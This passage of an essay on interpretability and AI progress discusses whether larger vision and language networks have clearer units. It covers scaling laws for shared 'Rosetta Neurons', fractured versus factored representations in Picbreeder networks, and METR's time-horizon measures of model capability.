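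In an exchange quoted in the same post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that the curve does not fit language models. Single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image networks are hard to interpret. The post's author suggested that current language models might not have got past the confusing stretch of the curve. Olah thought that superposition was the main cause of the difficulty in language models, whose features tend to be active more rarely than those of vision networks.

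Comparisons between vision networks support the curve only over the range Olah had already examined. Network Dissection found more detectors in GoogLeNet than in AlexNet, but people did not find the units of newer networks any clearer than GoogLeNet's. In 2026, Colin and colleagues found that the features of foundation models were even less clear to people than those of a network trained on labelled photographs. This could be read as the start of the curve's alien stretch, although a curve that goes down, up and down again can fit almost any result.

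### Shared units in larger networks

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the number and selectivity of "Rosetta Neurons" change with network size. Rosetta Neurons are units that behave alike in networks trained independently of each other. Dravid and others had found such units across a variety of vision networks in 2023.

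The networks were transformers, for images or for text. The researchers counted only the units in the layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so the objection to interpreting single axes of the residual stream does not apply. For vision, they paired a network that generates images with one that recognises or encodes them. They generated 50,000 images covering the ImageNet categories and recorded every unit's activation at each position in both networks. Where the grids of positions differed, they resampled one to fit the other. The similarity of unit *u* in one network to unit *v* in the other was the correlation of their activations:

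sim(*u*, *v*) = (1/*N*) Σₜ [(*u*ₜ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] × [(*v*ₜ − μᵥ)/σᵥ]

Here *t* runs over all *N* positions in all images, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. Two units counted as a match only if each was the other's most similar unit. Suppose the correlations between two units of network A and two of network B are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

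A1 and B1 match because each is the other's most similar unit. A2 is also most similar to B1, but it has no match because B1 is more similar to A1. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak. But untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not rise systematically with network size. In a separate test, generated images produced about 93% as many matches as real ones, so the choice of images made only a modest difference.

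The vision networks had between 80 million and 5 billion parameters, and between about 40,000 and 600,000 units. The number of shared units *R* followed a power law in the total number of units *x*:

*R* = *cx*^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The same range held for language models with up to 30 billion parameters and about 2 million units. An exponent below 1 means that larger networks have more shared units but that these make up a smaller part of the whole. If the total number of units grows tenfold:

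| Exponent α | Number of shared units | Their share of all units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 0.6 | × 4.0 | × 0.40 |
| 0.7 | × 5.0 | × 0.50 |

At an exponent of 0.6, increasing a network's size from 60,000 to 600,000 units would increase the number of shared units from 6,000 to about 24,000. The shared fraction would fall from 10% to about 4%, while the number of other units would rise from 54,000 to about 576,000.

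The power laws fit very well, with *R*² values around 0.99, but each vision curve has only three to five points. The largest networks also came from different families of image generators than the smaller ones, so they differed in more than size. The number of shared units rose steadily with size in DINOv2 but not in DINOv3. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because DINOv3's training places extra constraints on its intermediate layers.

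To explain the power law, they assume that a network has more features than units and that the features differ in importance. The feature of rank *r* has importance proportional to *r*^{−β}, with β greater than 1. The network has a limited budget for isolating features, meaning giving them units that respond to little else, and the budget grows in proportion to the number of units. Each further improvement in a feature's isolation helps less than the last. The best allocation is then

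*s*(*r*) = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for *r* below *r*₀, and 0 otherwise

where *s* measures how well a feature is isolated and *r*₀ is the rank at which isolation stops. The cut-off *r*₀ grows with the number of units to the power 1/β, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to β = 1.67. If *r*₀ is 100, the tenth most important feature has an isolation of about 45. With ten times as many units, *r*₀ rises to about 400 and the isolation of the same feature to about 460. Features that were already clear become much clearer, some new ones become clear, and a growing remainder stays mixed.

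The theory therefore predicts that only the shared units become more selective. To test this, Dravid and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a unit, along with maps of where it was active. They then asked the model whether a single visual feature explained all the images. At each network size, they tested five sets of 100 shared units and five sets of 100 other units. In CLIP-type networks, the fraction of units judged to have one meaning rose with network size among the shared units and fell among the others. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same trends.

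Judging a unit by its top 20 of 50,000 images is a lenient test of whether it has one meaning. GPT-5.4 judged a smaller fraction of units to have one meaning when it was given more images per unit, as one would expect if weaker responses reveal further meanings. But the gap between shared and other units remained. GPT-5.4 also used the 20 images to predict which of ten new images would activate a unit, with 79% accuracy. This test was also easy, because the five wrong answers came from the bottom half of the unit's activation range.

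The clearest example of a selective unit is a shared unit in Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, that seemed to respond to JavaScript. When Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick JavaScript functions from a collection in several programming languages, the selection scored 0.98 on F1, an average of precision and recall that reaches 1 for a perfect selection. An unshared unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 of a random selection. The shared unit is far more selective than the hidden units that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet, but it is one chosen example, and recognising a programming language may be easier than recognising an object.

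The split between the two groups helps explain why people can disagree about whether larger networks have clearer units. Suppose that 80% of the shared units and 30% of the others have one meaning in the smaller network above, and 90% and 28% in the larger one. The share of all units with one meaning falls from 35% to about 30%, so a researcher who tests random units will find the larger network slightly less clear. But someone who browses for striking examples will find about four times as many shared units, and those units will be clearer. The Spider-Man unit came from a search for striking examples.

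Even the rising selectivity of shared units would be a weak measure of general intelligence. In the theory, selectivity rises because the network has more units to divide among features. The theory doesn't cover reasoning or what the network can do with those features. Dravid and colleagues also point out that shared units are only part of what networks have in common, because some computations may involve whole groups of units.

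### The same output from different units

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, question whether better performance implies better representations. They studied tiny networks that each draw one picture, pixel by pixel. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows how the unit responds to every possible input, whereas feature visualisation samples only a few points of a unit's range.

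Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The networks started small and gained units and connections as they evolved. Kumar and colleagues took one that draws a skull, converted it to an ordinary layered form without changing what it computes, and trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks had the same output, but their units looked very different.

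In the evolved network, the units' pictures were simple and regular. The researchers call the network's representation unified and factored because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. The trained network had what they call a fractured entangled representation, which encoded the same regularity several times in disconnected pieces and mixed properties that should have been independent.

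A network that draws a face with two matching eyes could compute one eye and mirror it, so that changing a single weight widens both. Another network could compute each eye separately, so that changing a single weight widens only one eye and perhaps alters the mouth as well. The two networks would draw identical faces until someone changed a weight. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights of their networks, the evolved ones were much better at producing meaningful variations.

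This shows that networks can perform identically without having similar units, at least when each network draws a single picture. It doesn't show how common fractured representations are in large networks, where Kumar and colleagues present them as a hypothesis. The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved network grew gradually under human selection, without a fixed target, while the trained one had a fixed structure and a picture to copy.

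Kumar and colleagues think that studying single units can hide the problem, because a clear unit may be one of several disconnected copies. The reverse can happen too. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence separated the independent factors behind it on their own, early in training and even when this made their predictions somewhat worse. But the factors lay in groups of directions, so single units could look entangled even though the layer as a whole was well organised.

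Later work has begun to test whether the difference matters in practice. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a training term that rewards regular patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) presents evidence that such representations help a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, but does not settle how to find the right regularities in general. If these results extend to large networks, the organisation of a network's representations could help predict how well it will learn, and the ability to learn is closer to general intelligence than the clarity of single units is.

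### Measuring what systems do

Researchers who track progress towards general intelligence now mostly measure performance on tasks. A prominent measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

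Such measures have their own uncertainties. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. But these questions concern abilities that anyone can test without first deciding what a unit represents.

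These abilities have made Constantin's doubt outdated. A program has to work for every valid input, so writing a long one requires reasoning with general statements about kinds of things. Models learned to do this through training, without anyone first working out how concepts work. Whether this took the kind of breakthrough Constantin expected depends on whether the transformer, introduced later in 2017, counts as one. She had considered convolutional networks a minor advance.

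Someone who predicted rapid progress in 2012 because of the cat unit would have been right, but for a poor reason, since even among vision networks, the more capable ones have not reliably had clearer units. Dean's other argument, that more computing power and data would keep improving results, has held up much better.
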